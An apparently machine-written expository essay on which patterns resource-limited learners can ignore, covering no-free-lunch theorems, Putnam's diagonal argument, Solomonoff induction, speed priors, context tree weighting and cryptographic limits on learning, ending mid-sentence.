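# Which patterns a limited learner can ignore, and whether learning only some patterns can yield general intelligence

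## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

A learner can predict from experience only by finding patterns in it. Weather forecasters rely on the drop in air pressure that tends to come before a storm, readers guess the next word from the grammar of the sentence so far, and a machine-learning program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions about new data improve. All of these learners have limited time, memory and data, so each finds some patterns and misses others. Research in computer science, statistics and psychology bears on which patterns a learner can ignore.

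This topic involves two questions that are easily confused. The first is which kinds of regularity a limited learner could ignore while keeping most of its power to predict. The second is whether a learner that ignores them could still be generally intelligent. Answering the first does not settle the second, because a regularity can add almost nothing to average prediction and still be all there is to learn in a particular task. A learner may also predict badly for a very long time and still be the kind that could eventually master any task.

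### Regularities and the learners that use them

A regularity, or pattern, is any feature of data that lets some predictor do better than it could without using that feature. A feature that helps one predictor may be useless to another. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure how useful a piece of data is to a "predictive family", the set of models that an agent is able to use. Their measure is how much the family's best achievable prediction improves when the agent also sees that data.

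Their example is a batch of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Claude Shannon's classical information theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because the theory allows a reader unlimited computing power, which is enough to decrypt them. The messages are roughly useless to a family of ordinary language-processing models. Decrypting them makes them useful to those models, although it adds no information by Shannon's measure. If the family contains every possible model, the measure of Xu and colleagues equals Shannon's.

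A pattern class is a set of regularities with a common form. Dependencies between neighbouring words are one example. Another is parities, which are functions that compute whether the number of ones among a chosen set of bits is odd or even. Dropping a class means removing from the predictive family every model that uses it. The best prediction from the smaller family may be worse than before, but it can't be better.

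A designer might want a smaller family of models because real learners are resource-bounded, meaning they have fixed limits on computing time, memory and data. A rich family takes longer to search and contains more models that fit a small sample by luck. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, describes the designer's problem as choosing a hypothesis space large enough to contain a solution but small enough for the learner to generalise reliably from a reasonable amount of data.

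A learner's inductive bias is what the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). Every learner needs one. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of an intelligence test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and its fifth value is 58. Both answers fit the data, and people choose 10 because they prefer simple rules.

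*How to Shift Bias* uses terms from earlier work to distinguish an exclusive bias, under which a learner never considers certain concepts, from a preferential bias, under which it ranks them lower. The strength of a preference is measured by the number of examples needed to overturn the ranking. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that exclusion is unnecessary and usually undesirable. He fitted three kinds of curve to data from three functions of varying complexity: a second-order polynomial, a fifteenth-order polynomial, and a fifteenth-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with each higher power. The penalised curve matched or beat the others at every sample size, because it used the higher powers only when they were needed to fit the data. These are small problems in one dimension, where searching the larger space takes very little computation,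 so they do not show that a learner short of computing time can always keep every hypothesis open. The distinction matters for the question about range because a learner that only disfavours parities might still find one, which is impossible for a learner that excludes them.

### Measuring prediction and simplicity

The usual score for a predictor that states probabilities is log loss, the number of bits of surprise it suffers per outcome. If the predictor gave probability *p* to what then happened, its loss on that outcome is

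$$\text{log loss} = -\log_2 p .$$

A predictor that gave the actual outcome a probability of one has a loss of 0 bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one eighth gives 3 bits, and zero gives an infinite loss. Lower losses are better. The loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses on its successive outcomes.

Log loss is also a measure of compression. Arithmetic coding turns a predictor's probabilities into a code in which likely sequences take fewer bits, and the length of the code almost exactly equals the predictor's total log loss. Delétang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that training current language models minimises this same quantity. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) uses it to compare finished models, scoring each by the size of the ideal code as a percentage of the document's original size. The score leaves out the space needed to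 store the model itself, which is reasonable when comparing predictions, but a learner with little memory has to limit that space too.

One measure of a string's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has very low complexity despite its length because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of coin flips almost always has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

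No program can compute the measure in general, only approximate it. The measure also depends on the programming language, although switching languages changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed amount. That amount may not be small compared with the data, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) raises this objection to the popular claim that learning works because real-world data have low complexity: "low complexity relative to what, and why".

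More importantly, Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how hard the short program is to find. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a secret seed into a long string. If the generator is strong, no efficient test can tell that string from coin flips. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist, but nobody has proved it. The string would have low Kolmogorov complexity, but a limited learner couldn't find any pattern in it to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that whether data count as random or structured depends on the observer's computing power.

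### A worked example

Suppose data arrive in blocks of 100 bits. The first 50 bits are fair coin flips. Each of the next 49 bits copies one of those flips, correctly 90% of the time. The last bit is the parity of a secret set of 20 of the flips, the same set in every block.

A predictor that has learned nothing assigns probability one half to every bit and loses 100 bits a block. A learner that has learned the copying assigns probability 0.9 to each copied bit matching the original flip. It loses 0.152 bits when the two match, which happens nine times in ten, and 3.322 bits when they don't, for an average of 0.469. That is 0.531 bits less than guessing loses, or about 26 bits a block over the 49 copied bits. A learner that has also learned the secret set predicts the last bit with certainty and saves 1 more bit. So about 27 bits in each block are predictable, and the other 73 are noise that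 no learner can remove.

A learner that cannot detect parities therefore keeps 26 of the 27 bits, or about 96% of the predictable information. It keeps about 98% of the advantage in correct guesses, because the copies add 19.6 correct guesses per block over chance and the parity adds half a guess.

To someone who earns money only by predicting the last bit, the parity-blind learner is no more useful than a coin flip. Anyone who knows only 19 of the 20 flips in the set also faces even odds, which is part of why parities are so hard for many learners to find. A learner that knew the parity but missed all 49 copies would keep under 4% of the predictable information and still get the last bit right every time.

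There is a continuum between these cases. If the last bit counts *w* times as much as any other, the parity-blind learner keeps a share of 26/(26 + *w*). That is 96% at *w* = 1, half at *w* = 26, and under 3% at *w* = 1,000, even though the data and the learner stay the same. "Most predictive power" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify how much each outcome counts. Average log loss is one way to specify this, and it gives every bit of surprise the same weight. It is a sensible default when a learner's future tasks are unknown, but a poor guide when those tasks depend on a few outcomes.

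### Three reasons for ignoring a regularity

A learner may ignore a regularity because it cannot find it. The encrypted messages of Xu and colleagues contain such a regularity, and so does the output of a strong pseudorandom generator. A short program describes the pattern in each case, but the learner could not finish any search that would find it. Collecting more messages of the same sort would not help much, but having the key or vastly more computing power would.

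A learner may also ignore a pattern because it is rare. In a variant of the example, only one block in 10,000 carries a parity bit and the rest stop after 99 bits. There are about 47 trillion ways to choose 20 flips out of 50, so storing the right choice takes about 45 bits of memory. When every block ended in the parity, better predictions made up for that memory within 46 blocks. Now that takes around 450,000 blocks, even if the learner is given the right choice, and a learner with little memory would do better to store something else. Ignoring one such rare regularity loses little, but a world may contain a great many of them, and this long tail can add up to a large share of what there is to predict.

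A regularity may also be common and easy to find but irrelevant to the task. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment where an agent's actions affect its observations in complicated ways, but every action earns the maximum reward. An agent that models none of this structure scores as well as one that models all of it. They therefore distinguish an environment's complexity from its difficulty, which they equate with the complexity of the simplest good solution.

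Ignoring what does not matter can even help a learner. The forum post *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* observes that people cope with large amounts of data partly by trying to predict only the important parts. One commenter says this helps because a learner with limited modelling resources that uses them on irrelevant properties has less left for the relevant ones. A learner with unlimited resources would not face this trade-off.

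Different changes remove each of these reasons for ignoring a regularity. More computing power can let the learner find a hidden regularity, and more memory and a longer run of data can make a rare one worth storing. An irrelevant regularity stays irrelevant however large the learner grows, unless the task changes, and then it may become the only one that matters. The parity in the 100-bit block can be hidden, rare or irrelevant, depending on how the learner searches, how often the last bit appears and what the predictions are used for.

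### Three senses of general intelligence

Whether a learner with gaps can be generally intelligent depends on what "general" means, and writers use the word in at least three ways.

The most demanding sense is universal intelligence, which means success in all computable environments. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and include every environment that a computer program could in principle describe, provided that its total reward is bounded. A learner that permanently misses a class of patterns cannot succeed in all of these. For example, an environment that gives reward only for predicting the last bit of the 100-bit block is computable, but the parity-blind learner does no better than chance there. However, Legg and Hutter measure intelligence by degree. They add up the agent's performance over all environments and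 halve an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. A learner that fails only in environments with long descriptions loses little of its score, so the size of the penalty again depends on a choice of weights.

Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company Google DeepMind, proposes a weaker requirement. In a public dispute with the AI researcher Yann LeCun over whether human intelligence is general at all, he described a general system as one "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. A learner can meet this standard while missing almost every pattern it ever encounters, as long as it could eventually learn each of them. A learner with an exclusive bias fails if none of its possible models can express a parity, however much time and data it has, but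 a learner with a preferential bias that merely tries parities late passes, even if reaching them would take billions of years. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, object in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that this idealisation misses the point, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The objection has force against anyone who treats learnability in principle as a sign of ability in practice.

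Most working definitions of artificial general intelligence instead require broad competence, meaning good performance on the wide range of tasks that arise in the world. Goldfeder and colleagues survey these definitions and find that they differ over whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and over whether the tasks are those that humans can do, those that are important, or both. One definition in their survey requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and another requires better performance than humans at most economically valuable work. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) raises the possibility that human intelligence itself is broad only in this way, carrying over to tasks relevant to humans and not to much else.

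Goldfeder and colleagues hold that a definition so limited in scope should not be called a definition of "general" intelligence. Their objection to the label is fair, but it leaves open whether a learner with gaps could still be generally competent. Definitions alone cannot settle that, because it depends on which tasks actually arise and how many of them are like predicting the last bit, where success requires a pattern the learner lacks.

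## Proofs that every learner misses some patterns, and how simplicity priors choose which

Several theorems prove that every learner fails on some problem. People often cite them as evidence that no general-purpose learner can exist, whatever tasks actually arise. How much the theorems imply about a restricted learner depends on what each proof assumes about the data.

### Averaging over every possible problem

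The best-known results of this kind are the "no free lunch" theorems. In the version David Wolpert proved in 1996, a learner sees the correct labels of some items and has to guess the rest. If every possible labelling is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on the unseen items. With two possible labels, that average is 50%, the same as random guessing.

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a short proof of a simple version of the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose each of four items has the label 0 or 1, and all sixteen possible labellings are equally likely. Once the learner has seen three labels, two labellings still fit, one with each value of the fourth label. These two are equally likely, so the labels the learner has seen don't help it guess the fourth.

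Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive a related theorem from the fact that random data can't be compressed. Suppose that *n* items have labels drawn uniformly at random from *C* classes. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier *p* satisfies

$$\frac{n}{\ln 2}\,\bigl(\ln C - \text{CE}(p)\bigr) \;\le\; c + \log\frac{1}{\delta} + 2\log_2 K(p) + K(p) .$$

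Here CE is the classifier's average log loss, measured with natural logarithms, and ln *C* is the loss from random guessing, so the left-hand side is the number of bits the classifier saves over guessing on all *n* labels. *K*(*p*) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the classifier, and *c* is a small constant that depends on the programming language. If there are two labels and a million items, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to write down can beat random guessing by at most about a hundredth of a bit per label, which it could do by memorising some of the labels. A classifier that did better could be used to compress the labels, and random labels can almost never be compressed much. At most one string in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

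Both theorems need the labels to be uniformly random. That assumption makes seen labels uninformative about unseen ones in Wolpert's theorem, and it makes the labels incompressible in the theorem of Goldblum and colleagues. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the assumption is strange, because a learner that held it would think a green sky as likely as a blue one tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Such a world has no regularities, so a learner loses nothing by ignoring a whole class of them. We therefore can't use the theorems to work out how much a restriction harms a learner in a world that has regularities.

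In another version, which Goldblum and colleagues take from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, every learner has some task on which it probably does badly and another learner is perfectly accurate. This version doesn't use an average and holds even in a world full of patterns, but it only shows that at least one such task exists.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a way to construct the failure explicitly. He published the argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short form of it for predictors that assign a probability to the next bit:

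1. Take any predictor that a computer program can run, and compute the probabilities it gives for the first bit.
2. Let the first bit of the sequence be one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half.
3. Feed that bit to the predictor, compute its probabilities for the second bit, and again choose one that it gave at most even odds.
4. Continue in the same way for ever.

The resulting sequence is computable, because each step only requires running the predictor and comparing two numbers. The predictor loses at least 1 bit on every outcome, however long it learns. A predictor that contains the program for the sequence loses nothing. So no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern.

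The missed pattern can be very simple. Suppose a predictor uses only frequencies, so that after *a* zeros and *b* ones it gives the next bit a probability of (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1) of being a one. It starts at even odds, and if ties go to 1, Putnam's construction makes the first bit 1. The predictor then gives another 1 a probability of three quarters, so the second bit is 0. The counts are now equal again, so the cycle repeats and the sequence continues as 101010 and so on. A predictor that also uses the previous bit would learn this alternation quickly, but Putnam's construction would then produce a different sequence that it fails to predict.

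In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) works out how complex these sequences have to be. He considers predictors that name a definite next bit, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making errors on it. A predictor's own program, plus a few fixed instructions that reverse each prediction, generates a sequence that defeats the predictor. The sequence's Kolmogorov complexity therefore exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant.

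This leads to a lower bound on the size of powerful predictors. If a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, the sequence built to defeat it must have a complexity greater than *n*. But that sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity must be at least about *n*. Legg also shows that a predictor of roughly this size is enough. It stores how many programs of up to *n* bits produce output forever, runs all programs of up to that length in parallel until that many have produced enough bits, and predicts with one that matches the data so far.

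The theorem allows simple predictors to learn some complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always answers 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, even if a billion random bits come first. But no simple predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. So a learner with little memory, whose program must be small, will miss some sequence about as simple as itself, even with unlimited time and data.

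### Solomonoff's mixture

If no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, one response is to describe an ideal predictor that could, and to use it as a standard. Ray Solomonoff proposed such an ideal in 1964. Its main ingredient is a mixture of hypotheses. Let μ₁, μ₂ and so on be hypotheses that each assign a probability to every possible string of data, and give each a positive weight *w* so that the weights add up to at most one. The mixture's probability for a string *x*, and its prediction that the next bit will be *b*, are

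$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x), \qquad \xi(b \mid x) = \frac{\xi(xb)}{\xi(x)} .$$

As data arrive, hypotheses that predicted well gain influence and the others fade. The mixture's probability for the data can't be smaller than any single term in the sum. Taking logarithms of that inequality gives a bound on the extra loss:

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu_i(x) \;-\; \log_2 w_i .$$

The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's starting weight. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture's total loss is at most 10 bits greater than that hypothesis's, however long the sequence is.

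This bound is small for the 100-bit blocks, in which the last bit is the parity of a secret set of 20 flips. A mixture with equal weights on all 47 trillion possible sets would lose only about 45 bits more, in total, than a learner that knew the set from the start, so it needs very little data. But the bound doesn't limit computation, and a program that computed the mixture directly would have to update 47 trillion weights in every block.

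Solomonoff proposed including every computable hypothesis, so that the mixture excludes no computable pattern. Each hypothesis can have a positive weight because there are no more of them than there are programs. By Putnam's argument, no program can compute this mixture. If one could, the sequence built to defeat it would also be computable, and some hypothesis in the mixture would predict that sequence perfectly. The bound would then keep the mixture's total loss finite, but the sequence is built so that the mixture loses at least 1 bit on every outcome.

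The usual modern definition, which Leonid Levin made rigorous, enlarges the set of hypotheses so that the mixture belongs to it. It also admits programs that may at some point stop producing output. The probability of a string *x* is then the probability that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program, prints something starting with *x* when its input is a series of coin flips:

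$$M(x) = \sum_{p \to x} 2^{-|p|} ,$$

where the sum runs over the programs *p* that print *x*, and |*p*| is a program's length in bits. A computer can approximate *M*(*x*) from below by running more and more programs. A prediction, however, is a ratio of two such quantities, and Sterkenburg gives a proof that no program can approximate the predictions even in this one-sided way. The estimates do settle down eventually, but the user never knows how far off the current one is. Anyone who needs a prediction today has to stop the computation somewhere. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it again.

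### Whether the mixture justifies Occam's razor

In the formula for *M*, each extra bit of program length halves a program's contribution. This is a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. It is a preferential bias because it favours some hypotheses without excluding any computable ones. A hypothesis that takes 100 bits more to describe than its rival starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight, and overtakes the rival once its predictions have saved more than 100 bits. On a limited amount of data, a learner with this prior in effect ignores any pattern that takes more bits to describe than it saves.

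Solomonoff's followers often present this as a mathematical foundation for Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable. One difficulty is that program length depends on the machine. Sterkenburg points out that for a given string, one can choose two machines that make its complexity differ by any amount. A machine with a built-in instruction for the polynomial that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 would count 58 as the simple answer. Enough data would correct the machine's predictions, but the theory does not fix how much is enough for whichever machine someone has chosen.

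Sterkenburg's deeper objection is that the proofs don't depend on simplicity. The bound on extra loss holds because every hypothesis has some positive weight, and any assignment of positive weights will do. He also cites a theorem that the same family of priors arises when the machine's input comes from any of a wide range of other computable random sources instead of fair coin flips. The predictors are the same, but the link between short programs and high probability is gone. In his view, the theory supports including as many hypotheses as possible, and it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

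He also doesn't think "approximate the ideal" is useful advice, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and cut-off. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) similarly concludes that no version of Occam's razor can ground induction in general, because what counts as simple depends on one's perspective and prior beliefs. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects more bluntly that Legg and Hutter's criterion for choosing hypotheses is as imprecise as Occam's.

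Lattimore and Hutter defend the simplicity prior by arguing that problems whose labels have no short description are no more interesting than predicting coin flips. They prove that some algorithm does better than chance on average if problems come from Solomonoff's prior. They call this result "extremely weak", and it applies only when all but a fixed number of the items already have labels. They add that leaving the uniform distribution isn't enough, since all learners still perform equally on some non-uniform distributions.

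They also study an algorithm that picks the simplest labelling consistent with its examples, and find that its success depends on which examples it gets. In their illustration, each of the sixteen four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111 is labelled with its first bit. If the algorithm is given only the first eight strings, which are all labelled 0, it predicts 0 for every string and gets the remaining eight wrong. With examples chosen at random, it would very likely find the right rule. A simplicity prior can thus make a learner miss a very simple pattern when its examples also fit an even simpler one.

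Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real labels have short descriptions. They trained neural networks on several tabular datasets and two standard collections of labelled images, then used the networks to encode the labels, counting the size of the compressed network as part of the code. For most of the tabular datasets and both image collections, the code was much shorter than a direct list of the labels. Uniformly random labels could almost never be compressed this much. Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks are also biased toward simple data, which would help explain why one kind of network works in many fields.

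This evidence refutes the argument from no-free-lunch averages against general-purpose learners, but it doesn't answer Sterkenburg's argument. Particular neural networks can compress the labels, which means the labels suit a particular computable bias. Sterkenburg recommends finding out which data each such bias suits. Mathematically, a learner can rank patterns in any order. Whether it should rank them by length depends on the data and on the language that defines the lengths.

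### Charging for running time, and preferring weak hypotheses

Program length also leaves out something that matters to any learner in a hurry. A short program may take longer than the age of the universe to print its next bit, and Solomonoff's prior still ranks it above a slightly longer one that finishes at once. Levin proposed a measure of complexity that charges for time as well:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| + \log_2 t(p,x) \,\} ,$$

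where *t*(*p*,*x*) is the number of steps that program *p* takes to print *x*. Each doubling of the running time costs as much as one more bit of program, so a program that needs a trillion steps pays a surcharge of about 40 bits.

Jürgen Schmidhuber built a "speed prior" on this idea in 2002. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proposed a variant and proved the first general bounds on how well such priors predict. In the table, ℓ is a program's length and *t* is its running time. "Polynomial time" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data.

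| Prior | Weight of a program | What it provably learns | Worst-case time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | $2^{-\ell}$ | Any computable source | Not computable |
| Filan and colleagues | $2^{-\ell}/t$ | Any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time | At most doubly exponential |
| Schmidhuber | about $2^{-2\ell}/t$ | Any fixed sequence that a program can print in polynomial time | At most exponential |

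Filan and colleagues bound how many more errors a predictor using their own prior makes than one that knows the true source. If the informed predictor averages *L* errors in *n* steps, theirs averages at most 2*D* + 2√(*LD*) more, where *D* grows only as fast as log *n*. When the source is a fixed sequence, *L* is zero, so their predictor makes at most a number of errors proportional to log *n*. They leave open whether Schmidhuber's prior does as well on sources with a random element.

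Neither speed prior can be computed in polynomial time, and the proof applies Putnam's argument to running time. If the prior ran in polynomial time, so would a program for the sequence built to make its predictor err at every step. The guarantee would then cover that sequence, which is a contradiction. Filan and colleagues conclude more generally that Solomonoff's prior and the speed priors each learn a certain class of sequences and therefore can't belong to that class. An earlier method by Vladimir Vovk avoids this problem by fixing limits on program length and running time in advance. Its predictor runs in polynomial time but misses sources that need more time than the chosen limit allows.

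A speed prior doesn't ignore patterns just because they are hard to find. A pseudorandom generator with its seed is a short program that runs quickly, so a speed prior ranks it highly. The prior penalizes programs only for their length and running time. The time needed to find them is part of the time needed to compute the prior. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's prior can be computed in polynomial time on a sequence printable in polynomial time, but their bound contains a factor of 2^(2ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. For a 100-bit program, that factor is about 10⁶⁰.

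*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) proposes choosing hypotheses by their weakness instead of their description length. The weakness of a statement is the size of its extension, roughly the number of possibilities it leaves open. Bennett recommends the weakest hypothesis that still gives the right answers on the data, on the principle that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary". A weaker statement can be longer. For example, "the next bus is red, green or blue" is longer than "the next bus is red", but it is weaker because more buses would fit it. Bennett's central claim is that no other criterion for choosing among hypotheses needs fewer examples to generalise.

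The proof assumes a uniform distribution over the tasks that a given vocabulary can express. The preference for weakness follows from this assumption, whereas Solomonoff's theory gives Occam's razor no such justification. But it is no more obvious that tasks are evenly spread in the world than that labels are. If some tasks arise far more often than others, a learner could do better by favouring hypotheses that suit those tasks. A learner following Bennett's rule also commits to as little as possible beyond its data, so it ignores patterns in a different way from one that ranks them by length.

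### Context tree weighting: a restricted class that runs fast

Vovk's approach of fixing the limits in advance has a practical counterpart in context tree weighting, an algorithm from the 1990s for predicting binary sequences. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees. A program starts at a tree's root and chooses a branch based on the most recent bit, then the bit before that, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which gives the probability that the next bit is a one. The trees have a fixed maximum depth of *D* bits, and together they cover every process in which the probabilities for the next bit depend only on the last *D* bits.

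The number of trees grows extremely fast with depth. There are 26 trees of depth at most three, 458,330 of depth at most five, and about 210 billion of depth at most six. Context tree weighting computes the exact mixture over all of them in time proportional to *D* for each new bit. It can do so because the trees share their parts. The program stores one large tree and keeps, at each node, a count of the zeros and ones that have followed that context. Each node's probability for the data it has seen is an average of two quantities:

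$$P_{\text{node}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{\text{counts}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{\text{left}}\,P_{\text{right}} .$$

The first comes from the node's own counts, as if the tree ended there, using the same frequency formula that failed on the alternating sequence. The second is the product of the probabilities of the node's two branches, as if the tree continued. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to the bottom, so a tree of depth five needs six updates to revise a mixture of 458,330 hypotheses.

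These averages amount to a simplicity prior that gives larger trees less weight. Each tree learns its leaf probabilities from the counts, and its loss from estimating them rises with the number of leaves. By the bound for mixtures, the algorithm's total loss exceeds that of any tree in the class by at most the length of that tree's code. The bias is therefore preferential within depth *D* and exclusive beyond it, since no amount of data will make the algorithm use bits more than *D* places back.

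In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) used this algorithm to build an agent usually called MC-AIXI-CTW. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's extension of Solomonoff's mixture from prediction to action. It considers every course of events up to a fixed number of steps ahead, weighs each by the programs that would produce it, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can do this exactly, so Veness and colleagues replaced the mixture over all programs with context tree weighting, and the exhaustive look-ahead with a search that samples possible futures at random and concentrates on the promising ones.

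They describe the result as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI, and report "encouraging results" in various test environments with random events and hidden information. A shorter account, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), makes the same claims. The agent learned these environments from experience, so a fixed, fairly narrow class of patterns can support more than one task. The theoretical guarantee is narrower than AIXI's because it covers only environments that the trees can represent, where a fixed number of recent steps determines the odds of what happens next and those odds don't change over time.

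Even inside that class, what the agent can learn in practice depends on how the data are arranged. Suppose the agent receives each 100-bit block as a single observation. Its designers gave each bit of an observation its own tree, so it can tell the copied bits from the flips. If the copies come in the same order as the flips, each one repeats the bit 50 places back. A suffix tree can reach that bit only by first branching on the 49 bits in between, which takes about 10¹⁵ leaves, and each leaf has to gather its own counts. The agent would therefore do little better than guessing on the 49 copied bits, whose pattern the parity-blind learner found easily. If each copy came right after its flip, a tree that branched on a single bit would capture the pattern. The pattern is equally simple in both arrangements, but this class of trees has no efficient way to skip irrelevant bits.

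Recent work on approximating Solomonoff's ideal centres on neural networks. Sterkenburg cites *Learning Universal Predictors*, by Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), as an example of the usual approach, which limits the number of computation steps and comes closer to the ideal as the limit rises. His objection to approximation applies here too, because with any limit the predictor loses the universal guarantee that made the ideal attractive. How well it predicts then depends on its particular bias, which researchers have to study by experiment.

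### What the theorems leave open

Putnam and Legg prove that missed patterns exist, but their proofs don't estimate how often such patterns arise or how much a learner loses by missing them. The loss can be small. Take the sequence in which 1s are separated by one 0, then two 0s, then three, and so on. A short program can generate it, but once the gaps are longer than *D*, no suffix tree of depth *D* can predict when the next 1 will come. A predictor that always answers 0 misses every 1, but the first million bits contain only about 1,400 of them, so it is right more than 99.8% of the time. Those few errors would matter much more if the 1s marked, for example, the days on which a dam overflowed.

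The sequence in Putnam's proof is far worse for the predictor, which incurs at least one bit of loss at every step. But the construction produces that sequence by running the predictor itself. Weather and grammar don't depend on the predictor in this way, though an opponent's moves might. In a game where one player wins by guessing the other's next move, a player with a copy of the guesser's program can use Putnam's construction to choose every move. How much the theorem matters to a learner therefore depends partly on whether anyone around it is able and motivated to predict its predictions.

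Legg's theorem matters less in practice than it first appears to, because he also proves that the sequences only complex predictors can learn take extremely long to compute. A single short predictor will eventually learn every sequence whose *n*th bit some program can print within 2*ⁿ* steps, for all large enough *n*. Any physical process that a computer could simulate in reasonable time produces only sequences within this limit. But after *n* bits, this predictor runs every program up to *n* bits long for 2*ⁿ*⁺¹ steps each, which is about 5 × 10³⁰ steps in total when *n* is 50. So a short predictor always exists for sequences that a computer can generate in practice, and the obstacle for a limited learner is the amount of computation the search takes.

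## Patterns that no efficient learner can find

A cipher is secure only if an eavesdropper would take too long to find a usable pattern in the encrypted messages, even though a short program containing the key would reveal one. If today's ciphers are as strong as cryptographers believe, there are patterns with short descriptions that no learner can find in a reasonable time.

### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

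A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The usual example is multiplying two large prime numbers. A computer does this almost instantly, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. A program counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time. A function *f* is one-way if some efficient program computes it, but every efficient program that receives *f*(*x*) for a random *x* has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives that output. A negligible chance is one that shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the input's length.

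A strong pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator passes every efficient test exactly when no efficient program that sees the start of the string can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. Programmers use likely candidates for such generators every day. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Jax, a machine learning library that makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

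### Simple rules that are hard to learn

A pseudorandom function is a rule with a secret key that gives a bit for every input. To an efficient program without the key, those bits look random. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, show how a successful learner would break such a function:

1. Give the learner random inputs together with the bits that the unknown function assigns to them.
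2. Ask it to predict the bit for a new input, and check the answer.
3. If the function is truly random, the new bit is independent of everything the learner has seen, so the learner is right half the time.
4. If the learner does noticeably better on the keyed function, its success rate distinguishes that function from a random one. By definition, no efficient program can do this.

The learner therefore does no better than chance, however many examples it has time to read.

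Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant published a result of this kind in 1989 for classes that look much simpler. According to *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014), they showed that if certain cryptographic problems are hard, including breaking the RSA cipher, then no efficient algorithm can learn finite automata, Boolean formulae or circuits made of a few layers of threshold gates. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps track only of which of a fixed number of states it is in. A Boolean formula combines yes-or-no inputs using "and", "or" and "not". A threshold gate takes a weighted vote of its inputs.

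In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the key's owner can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore choose bits and encrypt them to produce as many labelled examples as she likes. A learner that used these examples to learn how to recover the bits from the encrypted messages would have broken the cipher. So if the cipher is secure and a class of formulae or circuits contains its decryption rule, that class must be hard to learn.

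A single threshold gate, by contrast, is easy to learn. According to Goldberg and colleagues, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, quickly finds weights that fit all the examples, and those weights also work on new cases if there are a moderate number of examples. Circuits with a few layers of gates, which Goldberg and colleagues compare to neural networks, are hard to learn under the assumptions of Kearns and Valiant.

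More data would not remove the difficulty. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set of hypotheses *H*, one of which is correct, and always finds one that fits its examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases is at most ε if the number of examples *m* satisfies

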